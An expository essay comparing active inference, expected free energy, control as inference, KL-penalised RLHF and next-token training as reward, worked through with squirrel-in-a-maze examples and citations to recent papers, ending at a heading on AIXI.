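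In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone argue that appealing to optimistic predictions brings desires back under another name. A prediction is optimistic only relative to what someone wants, which may be a feast with friends for one person and a day of solitary meditation for an ascetic. They also add an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that every bodily prediction comes true, and doubt that anyone would stay even then. In their best example, a pessimistic person who expects to drink too much tonight may bring less cash and ask friends to keep watch. If predictions drove action as the theory requires, the expectation would make that person drink more, and the friends, who now expect it too, would help them do so.

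Active-inference models can avoid this problem by keeping two separate distributions, a forecast of what will happen and a goal distribution. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the expected free energy*, insist on the separation and note that earlier papers blurred it by using the same symbol for both. The drinker's forecast can then include a hangover that the goal distribution leaves out. But this concedes most of the relabelling charge, because a goal distribution that can disagree with the forecast functions as a desire. The concession is a problem for the claim that surprise alone explains motivation. It is much less of a problem for active inference as a modelling method, because reinforcement learning also requires the theorist to supply the goal.

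Defenders also reply that surprise-minimisers are curious. Slate Star Codex quotes an interview in which Friston said that the first thing we would do on entering a dark room is turn on the lights, because that resolves uncertainty. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *Curious Inferences* that minimising prediction error over the long term leads to exploration. Sun and Firestone object that nobody says how long the long term is. They also raise the cases of a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip and a person who replays a favourite song, since neither seems to be improving their predictions.

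### Expected free energy

Active inference makes the curiosity reply exact with *expected free energy*, a score for each action or plan that the agent might choose. Let $q(x \mid a)$ be the probability that the agent gives to observing $x$ after action $a$, let $c$ be a hidden cause such as the location of food, and let $g(x)$ be the goal distribution. Then

$$G(a) = -\sum_x q(x \mid a)\ln g(x) \;-\; \sum_x q(x \mid a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(c \mid x, a)\,\|\,q(c \mid a)\big).$$

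The first sum is the expected surprise under the goal distribution. The second is the *information gain*, the average amount by which the observation will change the agent's belief about the cause. The agent chooses the action with the lowest $G$, so it favours observations that it prefers and observations that are informative about the cause.

Information gain also equals the entropy of the observation minus the entropy that would remain if the agent already knew the cause. Substituting this gives the other common form:

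$$G(a) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x \mid a)\,\|\,g(x)\big) + \sum_c q(c \mid a)\,\mathrm{H}\big[p(x \mid c, a)\big].$$

The KL divergence is the *risk*, which measures how far the agent's expected observations are from its preferred ones. The other term is the *ambiguity*, or how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew their cause. Looking for a nut in thick fog has high ambiguity, because a squirrel may or may not see a nut right in front of it.

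### Five options and one move

Suppose a squirrel has one move in a small maze. Food lies in the left arm or the right arm with equal probability. The squirrel can stay in the dark, watch a screen that shows one of eight patterns at random, read a cue that reveals where the food is, take a guaranteed snack, or try one arm. Finding the food has a utility of 1, the snack 0.6, and everything else 0.

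Let the goal distribution give each observation a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{utility})$, where β is the preference strength. With β = 5, finding the food is about 148 times as probable under this distribution as finding an empty arm. The logarithm of $g(x)$ is then β times the utility minus a constant, $\ln Z$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. For an action with expected utility $U$ and information gain $I$,

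$$G(a) = \ln Z - \beta\,U(a) - I(a).$$

The constant is the same for all five options, so the agent picks the one with the highest $\beta U + I$. Entropies and information gains in the table are in nats.

| Option | Expected utility | Entropy of the observation | Information gain | $\beta U + I$ at β = 5 | $\beta U + I$ at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Screen | 0 | 2.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
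| Cue | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Snack | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| One arm | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3.19 | 5.69 |

A reward maximiser takes the snack, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. So does an agent that minimises expected surprise under the goal distribution and ignores information. Its expected surprise is $\ln Z - \beta U$, so minimising it ranks the options exactly as maximising utility does. In this example "surprise" just means disutility, much as Sun and Firestone suspected. This equivalence is the simplest case of a general theorem that active inference can maximise reward.

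The active-inference agent behaves differently because of the information term. Trying an arm reveals where the food is, which adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, to the arm's value. The agent therefore prefers an arm to the snack when $0.5\beta + \ln 2 > 0.6\beta$, or when β is below $\ln 2 / 0.1$, about 6.9. At that threshold, the goal distribution makes food 1,024 times as probable as an empty arm. Below it, the agent gives up a tenth of a unit of expected utility for information it can't use, because it has no second move. It never reads the cue, because an arm reveals the same fact and might also contain the food.

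An agent that minimises only the entropy of its observations comes closest to the agent in the original dark-room objection. It can predict both the dark and the snack perfectly, so it is indifferent between them and would eat only by chance. It avoids the other three options.

A passive predictor has no preference among the options. Suppose it learns from records of 100 squirrels, of which 70 took the snack, 20 tried an arm and 10 watched the screen. Its cross-entropy loss is lowest when its predictions match those frequencies. If it then acts by sampling from its predictions, it takes the snack 70% of the time and earns 0.52 on average. If it had learned from squirrels that only watched the screen, it would do the same, and its loss could be just as low.

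### The noisy screen

So far no agent has chosen the screen, but one rewarded for its own prediction error would choose it every time. Designers of reinforcement-learning agents sometimes add a reward like this to encourage exploration, because an agent is usually wrong about what it hasn't seen before. In the maze, the screen gives an average surprise of 2.08 nats, the cue and the arms give 0.69, and the dark and the snack give none. If the food stays where it is, the arms stop being surprising after one visit, but the thousandth random pattern on the screen is as unpredictable as the first, so the agent keeps watching. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. It is roughly the reverse of the dark-room problem, in which an agent that avoids surprise gets stuck where nothing happens.

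Rewarding information gain instead of error seems to solve this, because the patterns reveal nothing about the food. In the risk-plus-ambiguity form, the screen's variety lowers its risk by $\ln 8$, and its ambiguity adds $\ln 8$ back.

But this depends on what the agent's model counts as a hidden cause. If the model treats the pattern as a fact about the screen that the squirrel can learn by looking, then looking has an information gain of $\ln 8$. The active-inference agent then watches the screen unless β exceeds $2\ln 4$, about 2.8, and endlessly learns useless facts. One remedy is to count only what the agent learns about things that stay fixed, such as how often each pattern appears. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, include a term of this kind, which they call novelty. For a new screen, this term shrinks as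 the squirrel learns the odds. An agent that used novelty alone would eventually lose interest in the screen, but the modeller still has to decide which facts the agent should be curious about.

A designer can't replace information gain with a fixed reward for looking at the cue, because the gain depends on what the agent already knows. The agent gains 0.69 nats from the first reading and nothing from the second. Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf describe the information-gain term of expected free energy as a reward that depends on the policy.

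### Whether free energy implies curiosity

Supporters of active inference often present the information term as an advantage over reinforcement learning, where designers add curiosity by hand. They argue that everything in an organism, including whatever chooses its plans, changes to lower free energy. In their view, an agent must therefore expect itself to choose plans that will lower free energy in future, and it has to use expected free energy because it doesn't know the future.

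Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, point out that this argument doesn't say how to define the free energy of something that hasn't happened yet. The definition they consider most natural keeps the form of ordinary free energy and averages it over the observations the agent might make. They call it the *free energy of the future*. If $g(c, x)$ is a generative model biased towards the agent's goals, the two candidates are

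$$\text{free energy of the future} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(c \mid x, a) - \ln g(c, x)\big]$$

$$\text{expected free energy} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(c \mid a) - \ln g(c, x)\big].$$

The free energy of the future uses the belief that the agent will hold after the observation, while expected free energy uses the belief that it holds beforehand. Expected free energy is therefore exactly the free energy of the future minus the information gain. On this analysis, an agent that minimises expected free energy is curious because the objective is defined to reward learning.

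The bonus also lets an agent lower its expected free energy while its expected surprise rises. Ordinary free energy is an upper bound on surprise, but expected free energy is usually less than expected surprise. At β = 5, the squirrel tries an arm, which has an expected free energy 0.19 nats lower than the snack but an expected surprise half a nat higher under the goal distribution.

Millidge and colleagues conclude that an agent using the free energy of the future would explore as little as possible, because this objective penalises changes in the agent's beliefs, just as ordinary free energy penalises complexity. In the five-option example with exact beliefs, an equal gain in accuracy cancels the penalty, so the agent is not discouraged from exploring but has no incentive to explore either. It takes the snack whatever the value of β.

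All three also co-wrote "Curious Inferences", which appeared the same year and relies on the information term to make agents leave dark rooms. The two positions are compatible because an agent that minimises expected free energy leaves the room, but the free-energy principle doesn't obviously require an agent to minimise expected free energy.

Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the *free energy of the expected future*, which is the KL divergence between what the agent predicts and what it desires. This has a clear meaning and keeps the information term. It also reduces to ordinary free energy once the observation has arrived, so one objective can serve for both perception and planning. Unlike expected free energy, it leaves out the ambiguity term, and they note that this draws the agent towards states whose observations it can't predict. In the maze, the noisy screen's risk is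 $\ln 8$ below that of the dark, and without an ambiguity term to offset this, the agent watches the screen until β reaches about 2.8. They describe their objective as a fairly straightforward plug-in replacement for many agents, which seems optimistic for any agent that can encounter a source of noise like the screen.

Kenny goes further and does without expected free energy. According to Kenny, the free-energy principle doesn't define it precisely. Kenny starts from a model of how states follow one another and produce observations, treats future states and observations as additional hidden causes, and looks for the predictions with the smallest KL divergence from the model. This divergence equals variational free energy for perception, while for action it differs by an entropy term from a version of expected free energy that nobody had been using.

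Champion and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether the different formulas called expected free energy are the same quantity. They find four in the literature. Two are given above, one with information gain and the other with risk and ambiguity. The third measures risk over hidden states instead of observations, and the fourth combines the entropy of future states with an expected energy. The definition that uses risk over hidden states can be justified by starting from the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred states. But only two of the four formulas follow from that definition, and the one with information gain isn't among them. All four can be recovered from the definition that uses risk over observations, two of them as upper bounds, but nobody has derived that definition from anything more basic.

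Recovering all four also restricts what an agent may prefer. Suppose a squirrel smells nuts 60% of the time when they are nearby and 40% of the time when they aren't. It might prefer to smell nuts 80% of the time. To find the matching preference over states, let $s$ be the preferred probability that nuts are nearby:

$$0.6\,s + 0.4\,(1 - s) = 0.8$$

The solution is $s = 2$, which isn't a probability. Even if nuts were always nearby, the squirrel would smell them only 60% of the time. Champion and colleagues stress that working agents can avoid the conflict by having preferences over either observations or states, but not both. The conflict is a problem for the claim that all the formulas are versions of one quantity.

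They also discuss a 2023 derivation by Friston and colleagues from statistical physics, in which the definitions do agree. It applies to systems that have almost no random fluctuations and can observe the state of the world nearly exactly. Ambiguity is then close to zero, so Friston and colleagues accept that the ambiguity term is redundant for such systems, but they keep it in applications so that agents will look for unambiguous situations. But a noisy screen is entirely ambiguous, and in the maze only this term stops a squirrel with weak preferences from watching it.

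Nuijten and colleagues have made the most complete attempt to derive curiosity from ordinary variational free energy. They add three *epistemic priors* to the agent's generative model. These priors make a plan more probable in advance if it could lead to many different states, a state more probable if its observations are predictable, and an observation more probable if it would teach the agent about fixed features of the world. Nuijten and colleagues prove that the variational free energy of this enlarged model equals the average expected free energy of the agent's plans, plus a penalty for changing beliefs and a constant. An agent can therefore plan with the same kind of calculation it uses for perception.

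The proof is less satisfying as an explanation of curiosity. A prior normally records what an agent believes before it starts to reason, but these priors depend on beliefs the agent is still working out. They also already contain the curiosity, because an agent will choose informative plans only if it has a prior in favour of them. The proof shows that variational inference can express curiosity, but it doesn't explain why a creature that merely persists should have those priors.

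### A second move

Curiosity may not need a term of its own. Give the squirrel two moves, and let a door shut behind it once it takes the snack or enters an arm, so that it spends any remaining time in the dark. The reward maximiser now compares these plans:

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Take the snack | 0.6 |
| Try an arm at random | 0.5 |
| Read the cue, then enter the arm it indicates | 1 |

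The reward-maximising squirrel reads the cue, and would give up as much as 0.4 units of utility to do so. It gets no separate reward for information, but the cue is valuable because it changes what the squirrel does next. The active-inference agent also reads the cue at every β above zero, so an observer who saw only this version of the maze couldn't tell the two agents apart.

The two objectives value information differently when it can't improve the current choice. If the cue is right only 55% of the time, following it earns 0.55 on average, so the reward maximiser ignores it and takes the snack. The active-inference agent still gives reading the cue a small positive value, about 0.005 nats. Reading it could waste time, or it could help later if the squirrel returns to a maze where such knowledge matters. A reward maximiser would also consider that possible benefit, but only if its model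 included the later visits.

The reward maximiser has to plan with a policy, in which the second move depends on what the agent has seen. A planner that compares fixed sequences of actions will score "read the cue, then go left" and "read the cue, then go right" at 0.5 each, and take the snack. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, tested how much this matters in a harder maze. The goal was at one of two places, and a cue revealed which. After reading the cue, the agent landed at a random spot, so its next move had to depend on where it was. With a control knob turned fully up, the agent earned 1 at the end for reaching the goal and lost 1 for reaching a wrong place. A safe refuge earned 0.33.

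Over 100 episodes, a standard active-inference planner that compared fixed sequences of moves read the cue in 55 and reached the goal in 12. Another agent had epistemic priors, but its planned moves couldn't depend on where it would be or what it would learn. It read the cue in every episode and reached the goal in one. An agent with the same priors, whose moves could depend on both, reached the goal in 98 episodes. An established method that searches a tree of possible futures reached it in 95.

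The result for a planner with no epistemic priors seems to contradict the two-move example, but this planner wasn't a full reward maximiser. It planned as if its later moves could depend on the goal's location even if it hadn't visited the cue, so the visit seemed to add nothing. It never visited the cue and reached the goal 44% of the time, and Nuijten and de Vries conclude that methods without an epistemic component don't seek information. The planner earned −0.12 on average, while the agent that read the cue every time and could act on it earned 0.967. A planner that maximised expected reward and knew it could act only on what it had seen would have gone to the cue.

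## How each objective can be rewritten as another

In the maze, the active-inference agent made the same choices as a reward maximiser once its preferences were strong enough. Such agreement is common because the exponential of a reward can serve as an unnormalised probability, and the logarithm of a probability as a reward. Theorists have used these two steps to translate the objectives into one another, but each translation holds only under certain conditions and includes something the theorist is free to choose.

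### Reward as evidence

Rewards add up over time, whereas the probabilities of independent events multiply. The exponential function turns sums into products, and Sergey Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, uses this to present *control as inference*, in which an agent chooses its actions by inferring them. (He is not the Levine of the pizza drone, whose first name is Lionel.)

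The agent's model has an extra yes-or-no variable at each step, which is "yes" if the step was optimal. The probability of "yes" is $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and β is the preference strength. A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward may be above zero, but subtracting a constant from every reward achieves that without changing the result. The agent then assumes that the answer was "yes" at every step and works out which actions it probably took. By Bayes' rule,

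$$p(\tau \mid \text{yes at every step}) \propto p(\tau)\,\exp\Big(\beta \sum_t r_t\Big)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory $\tau$ for an agent that acts at random.

Suppose a squirrel can take a walnut worth 1, an acorn worth 0.5 or some bark worth 0, and always gets what it reaches for. It chooses each item with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the item's worth. With β = 1, it takes the walnut about 51% of the time, the acorn 31% and the bark 19%. With β = 5, it takes the walnut 92% of the time. This policy maximises expected reward plus $1/\beta$ times the policy's entropy, which is the objective of *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reward maximisation is the limit as β grows. Discounting can be rewritten too, since a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$ is equivalent to a 10% chance, after every action, that the agent enters a state it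 can't leave and receives no more reward.

The method goes wrong when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose the squirrel must choose between a guaranteed snack worth 0.6 and an arm of the maze that half the time contains food worth 1. With β = 5, the snack has a weight of $e^3$, about 20. The arm's weight is the average of $e^5$ and 1, about 75, so the squirrel favours the arm by nearly four to one even though the snack pays more on average. Raising β makes this worse. The squirrel assumes that its action succeeded, and from that it infers something about the world as well as about the action. Given that trying the arm was optimal, it puts the chance that the food was there at 99.3%, when the actual chance is 50%. Sergey Levine describes such an agent as optimistic and risk-seeking.

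He fixes this by replacing exact inference with variational inference. The agent may adjust its policy, but the results of its actions must keep their real probabilities, so the squirrel can't infer that it will be lucky. It then takes the snack 62% of the time at β = 5, and nearly always at high β. Theories usually use free energy because exact inference takes too much computation. Here it is used because exact inference gives the wrong answer, while the restricted version recovers expected reward.

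*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) also finds a shortcoming in the framework. It defines reinforcement learning as the problem of learning to control an unknown system and recommends a modification, K-learning, that handles the statistical side of that problem more carefully.

### Utility as the logarithm of a goal

Lionel Levine sets out the correspondence between a utility maximiser and what he calls an active predictor. Both start with a world model, and they differ as follows:

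| | Utility maximiser | Active predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the world model | a utility $u(\tau)$ for each trajectory | a goal distribution $g$ over observations, and a set of allowed beliefs |
| Updating beliefs | exact Bayes | the allowed belief with the lowest variational free energy |
| Choosing a policy | highest expected utility | lowest expected free energy |

If the agent may hold any belief, the two ways of updating beliefs give the same result. The equation

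$$u(\tau) = \sum_t \ln g(x_t)$$

translates the goals. Any bounded utility for observations is the logarithm of some goal distribution, up to a constant. The equation doesn't cover every utility, because it requires one that adds up over time and depends only on what the agent observes. The keeper who wants the squirrel to bury at one tree and eat at the other has no such utility unless the observation includes the squirrel's last action. Nor does a squirrel that cares whether its buried nuts are safe, even if it will never dig them up.

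The translation also turns the scale of the utility, which utility theory leaves open, into the strength of the preference. Doubling every utility doesn't change how a utility maximiser ranks lotteries, but it does change the goal distribution. The squirrel that gives "fed" a probability of 15/16 and "hungry" 1/16 prefers being fed by $\ln 15$, or about 2.7 nats. Doubling that preference raises the probability of "fed" to 225/226. An active-inference agent weighs this preference against information, also measured in nats, so after the doubling it will give up less food for information.

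### One formula for a language model

Training a language model with reward can combine all three objectives. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of turning a base model into an assistant. A separate model learns to predict which of two replies people prefer, and its score for a reply $x$ is used as the reward $r(x)$.

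If training maximised only this reward, the best policy would give the highest-scoring reply every time. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse*. They cite work on translation, summaries, stories and computer code in which maximising reward made the output less fluent or less varied. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model $\pi_0$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

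(Korbak and colleagues use β for the reciprocal, so their β grows as the penalty does.) Multiplying by $-\beta$ and writing out the KL divergence gives

$$-\beta J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x) \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{\beta r(x)}}.$$

This is a variational free energy. The trained model $\pi$ plays the part of the belief, and the reply plays the part of the hidden cause. The base model is the prior, and the evidence is the verdict that the reply was a good one. In the earlier terms, $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r]$ is the inaccuracy and the KL divergence from the base model is the complexity. Free energy is lowest at the exact posterior, so the best model under the penalised objective is

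$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{\beta r(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Next-token training supplies $\pi_0$, people's judgements supply $r$, and lowering the free energy combines them.

Suppose there are three possible replies, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the weights are 0.7, $0.2e \approx 0.54$ and $0.1e^2 \approx 0.74$. They add up to 1.98, and dividing by that total gives the second row of this table:

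| β | Reward-0 reply | Reward-1 reply | Reward-2 reply | Average reward | KL from base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 1.88 | 1.83 |
| → ∞ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

As β approaches zero, the penalty outweighs the reward and the result is the base model, which only predicts text. As β approaches infinity, the model becomes a pure reward maximiser that always gives the same reply.

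Filtering the base model's replies can give the proportions in the β = 1 row without any training. A judge accepts each reply with probability $e^{r-2}$, which is 14% for reward 0, 37% for reward 1 and 100% for reward 2. The judge accepts about 27% of all replies, and these occur in the proportions 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. Korbak and colleagues count such filtering as another way of sampling from a posterior.

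The prior has a lasting effect. If the base model gives a brilliant reply a probability of one in a billion, the reply needs a reward of about 21 at β = 1 to get a weight of 1. A reply with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability at every finite β. If several replies tie for the highest reward, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the base model, even in the limit of large β.

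### Whether this is still reinforcement learning

Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning isn't a good framework for this kind of training. Maximising reward without the KL penalty makes the model collapse. Generative distributional control, which minimises a different KL divergence and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. They infer that the training succeeds because it minimises a divergence rather than because it maximises reward.

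One can still describe the penalised objective as a reward, by giving the model $r(x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\big(\ln \pi_0(x) - \ln \pi(x)\big)$ for each reply. But this reward depends on the model's own probability of giving the reply, so the same reply receives less reward as the model becomes more likely to give it. The reward functions in the reward hypothesis don't depend on the model's probabilities.

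The argument is less convincing about why collapse is bad. Korbak and colleagues say that people wouldn't want a model to give one reply every time, even if the reward captured their preferences perfectly. A defender of reward could answer that people who want variety have preferences about collections of replies, which a reward for single replies leaves out. This is the enlarged-state reply again. It is correct in principle, but the KL penalty is much easier to compute than a reward for collections.

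The equation for $\pi^*$ describes the best possible model, which training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the result as only suggestive of what happens in practice. It says that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence. It also reports a finding that, at the same divergence, a model trained with the penalty scored higher on the imperfect reward used in training but no higher on the true reward.

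Korbak and colleagues also mention a pattern that their account doesn't explain: average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training. The equation does imply this for small β, because the gain in reward is then proportional to β and the divergence to β². But that doesn't explain why the pattern should continue when the model has moved a long way from the base model.

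### When minimising free energy maximises reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, work in the opposite direction and ask when an active-inference agent earns as much reward as possible. They give each state a preference proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is its reward. If the agent can see which state it is in, the expected free energy of a plan is

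$$G = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}] - \text{entropy of future states} + \text{constant}.$$

As β grows, the reward term outweighs the entropy. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy is among those with the highest expected reward. If several plans tie on reward, the agent picks the one with the most varied future states. They assume that the agent already knows the reward and how its actions change the world. If it can't see the state directly, its inferences must also be exact.

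The theorem describes what happens as β grows. It doesn't cover an agent whose goal distribution allows only the best outcome, because such an agent would give both the snack and the uncertain arm an infinite free energy and couldn't choose between them. For a given task, β is large enough if β times the smallest gap in expected reward exceeds the largest difference in entropy or information. This gave a threshold of 6.9 in the five-option maze, and would have given about 690 if the gap had been a hundredth as large.

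Even with sharp preferences, the standard form of active inference is guaranteed to maximise reward only when the agent plans one step ahead. It scores fixed sequences of actions, so it can fail in the same way as the fixed-sequence planner in the two-move maze. Suppose a squirrel can take a snack worth 0.6 or jump onto a swaying branch that carries it left or right with equal probability. From there, a leap in the matching direction reaches a nut worth 1. The squirrel will see where it has landed before it leaps, so jumping is worth 1. But each fixed sequence that starts with the jump scores at most 0.5, so a squirrel that plans this way takes the snack.

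A recursive version, *sophisticated inference*, starts with the last decision and works backwards. It first finds the best leap from each side, then values the jump assuming the squirrel will make that leap. In the limit of large β, this is the same as *backward induction*, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo used in 1913 to analyse chess. Da Costa and colleagues prove that the recursive scheme maximises reward over any finite number of steps. They add that working versions generally use approximate inference, so the result depends on how good the approximation is.

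In the branch example, a stronger preference for reward (a higher β) leads the standard agent to get less reward. Jumping has $\ln 2$ more entropy than taking the snack, because the squirrel could land on either side. When β is below 6.9, that bonus is enough to make the agent jump, and it then sees where it is, plans again and gets the nut. Above 6.9, it takes the snack, which is the smaller reward.

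### The bonus as a substitute for planning

Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives a general account of the bonus by comparing three agents that all update their beliefs when they observe something. The best possible reward maximiser takes into account, when planning, that it will learn as it goes. A naive planner chooses actions as if it would learn nothing more. The standard active-inference agent plans in the same naive way but gets a bonus for information. The difference in value between the first two agents' plans is the *value of information*, and Wei argues that the bonus partly makes up for this difference.

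He proves upper limits on how much less reward the naive planner and the active-inference agent get than the best policy. The limits differ in only one term, which is lower for active inference. With a discount γ and a largest reward of $R_{\max}$, the main penalty for ignoring future information is proportional to $\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, and the bonus subtracts an amount proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$. For $R_{\max} = 1$ and γ = 0.9, these expressions equal 90 and 10, so the bonus removes about 11% of the penalty. For γ = 0.99, it removes about 1%.

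The result is therefore weaker than "expected free energy approximates the best policy" suggests, because a lower upper limit on loss doesn't prove that the active-inference agent actually loses less. Wei also assumes that the agents gain at least 2 nats of information at every step, equivalent to identifying one of more than seven equally likely possibilities. The cue in the maze provides only 0.69 nats. He calls the assumptions conservative and notes that in many environments the uncertainty disappears after a few steps, so all three agents do about equally well.

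In sophisticated inference, however, the bonus counts information twice, because the recursive agent already plans to use what it learns and so its planning includes the full value of information. Wei shows that with the bonus the agent maximises reward plus $1/\beta$ times information gain, and might collect information at the expense of its task. An ordinary reward maximiser is never worse off for knowing more, but an active-inference agent can be. Suppose an active-inference squirrel has one move in the maze. It scores $\beta$ if it already knows where the food is, and $0.5\beta + \ln 2$ for trying an arm if it doesn't. The ignorant squirrel therefore scores higher when $\beta$ is below about 1.4.

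### Choosing preferences and designing rewards

These theorems take the goal distribution as given. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, argue that choosing this distribution amounts to designing a reward function. A "soft" goal, which gives some probability to squares near the target, corresponds to rewarding partial progress. A "hard" goal, which puts nearly all the probability on the target, corresponds to rewarding only success. Setting a different target for each step corresponds to *reward shaping*, in which a designer rewards intermediate steps.

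Torresan and colleagues tested the four combinations on a three-by-three grid, where agents had to learn what their moves did and get from one corner to the opposite corner in four moves. They ran ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes. With hard goals and intermediate targets, every agent succeeded from the eighth episode onwards. Without intermediate targets, agents made more mistakes but found all six routes and learned more about the grid. Reinforcement-learning designers face a similar choice between guiding an agent and letting it explore.

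The agents without intermediate targets also rated some failing plans above successful ones. Suppose the goal distribution gives the target a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. An agent that knows a successful route expects to be on the wrong square for three steps and on the target at the fourth. The surprise under the goal distribution is 4.61 nats for each wrong square and 0.08 for the target, or 13.9 in total. The agent might consider all nine squares equally likely at every step of a plan it has never tried. The expected surprise of that plan is 16.4 nats, so a reward maximiser would choose the known route. But risk is expected surprise minus entropy. The known route has no entropy, so its risk is 13.9 nats, while four steps of complete uncertainty have an entropy of 8.8 nats, which reduces the untried plan's risk to 7.6. An agent that minimises risk therefore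 prefers the untried plan. Torresan and colleagues see this as a hidden drive to explore, in addition to the terms that active inference includes for that purpose. Agents that use a reward and agents that use a goal distribution can therefore behave differently, even though the two may encode the same goal.

### Next-token prediction as a policy gradient

Next-token training also has a translation into reward. A *policy gradient* is a learning rule in which an agent samples actions and makes each one more likely in proportion to the reward it earned. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, treat a language model as a policy, the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. If the correct token is $x$, then lowering the cross-entropy loss means following the gradient of $\ln \pi(x)$, and

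$$\nabla \ln \pi(x) = \frac{1}{\pi(x)}\nabla \pi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[r(a)\,\nabla \ln \pi(a)\big], \qquad r(a) = \begin{cases} 1/\pi(x) & \text{if } a = x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The next-token prediction gradient is a policy gradient for an episode that lasts one token. The model receives no reward for a wrong token, and its reward for the correct token is larger the lower the probability it gave that token.

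The feeder example shows why the reward needs this form. If every correct guess earned a reward of 1, the model would do best by always guessing "nothing", the most common outcome. With a reward of $1/\pi$, if the model gives hawks a probability of 1/16, a correct guess of "hawk" earns 16. Hawks come one morning in eight, so guessing "hawk" earns 2 on average, and the model learns to guess it more often. When the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, every guess earns 1 on average, and the model stops changing.

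But a model can't raise its expected reward by predicting better. It produces the correct token with probability $\pi(x)$ and then earns $1/\pi(x)$, so its expected reward is always 1. The gradient works because Wu and colleagues hold the reward constant during each update and recalculate it afterwards. Each update therefore follows the direction a reward maximiser would take, but the reward function changes between updates.

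The data also differ from those in reinforcement learning because, as Wu and colleagues note, ordinary training takes its tokens from the corpus and not from the model. Sutton's objection to calling next-token prediction a goal therefore still applies after the rewriting. The model cannot gain later by accepting a loss now, and it has nothing to discover by exploring. The rewriting is useful for designing new training objectives, and Wu and colleagues use it to vary how strongly training favours the correct token.

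This translation and the one for human feedback use the KL divergence in opposite directions. Next-token training lowers $\mathrm{KL}(\text{data} \,\|\, \text{model})$, whereas training with reward and a penalty lowers $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{target})$. If a model only ever gives one of two equally good replies, the first divergence is infinite and the second is small. Next-token training therefore penalises a model heavily for leaving out something that people write, while training with reward penalises it less for settling on one good answer.

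### What absorbs the difference

Each translation needs certain conditions, and something in it has to absorb whatever the two objectives don't share:

| Translation | Conditions | What absorbs the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reward into inference | chance events keep their real probabilities | β and the prior over actions |
| Reward with a KL penalty into free energy | training reaches the best possible model | the base model and β |
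| Expected free energy into reward | known environment, exact inference, recursive planning, very large β | the goal distribution |
| Next-token loss into reward | one-token episodes, text that the model can't affect | a reward that changes with the model's own probabilities |

These choices leave a lot of freedom. For any two language models $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ that give every reply some probability, $\pi$ is the best possible result of training $\pi_0$ with a KL penalty if the reward is $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$. Wei mentions a similar idea, based on one reading of a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald, that for any choices and any reward, some prior beliefs make those choices optimal. This can't be true without restrictions. If a squirrel knows exactly what a scrap and a feast contain, and the feast has the higher reward, no belief makes it optimal to take the scrap.

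A theorist can also move any preference for certain actions from the prior into the reward, as Sergey Levine points out. In the example with three replies, the trained model gave them probabilities of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. One explanation is a base model with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. But a base model that found all three equally likely, with rewards of −0.36, −0.61 and −0.30, would lead to the same behaviour. The second reply has the middle reward in the first explanation but the lowest in the second. For a language model, researchers can check which explanation is right by looking up the base model's probabilities, but they have no such record of what a squirrel would do without its rewards.

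## Whether reward needs prediction, and whether prediction supplies a goal

Rewriting one objective as another doesn't show whether an agent needs both. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000, helps with this question because it separates prediction from reward. One part predicts the consequences of each possible action, and the other uses those predictions to choose the actions with the highest expected return.

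### Predicting with every program

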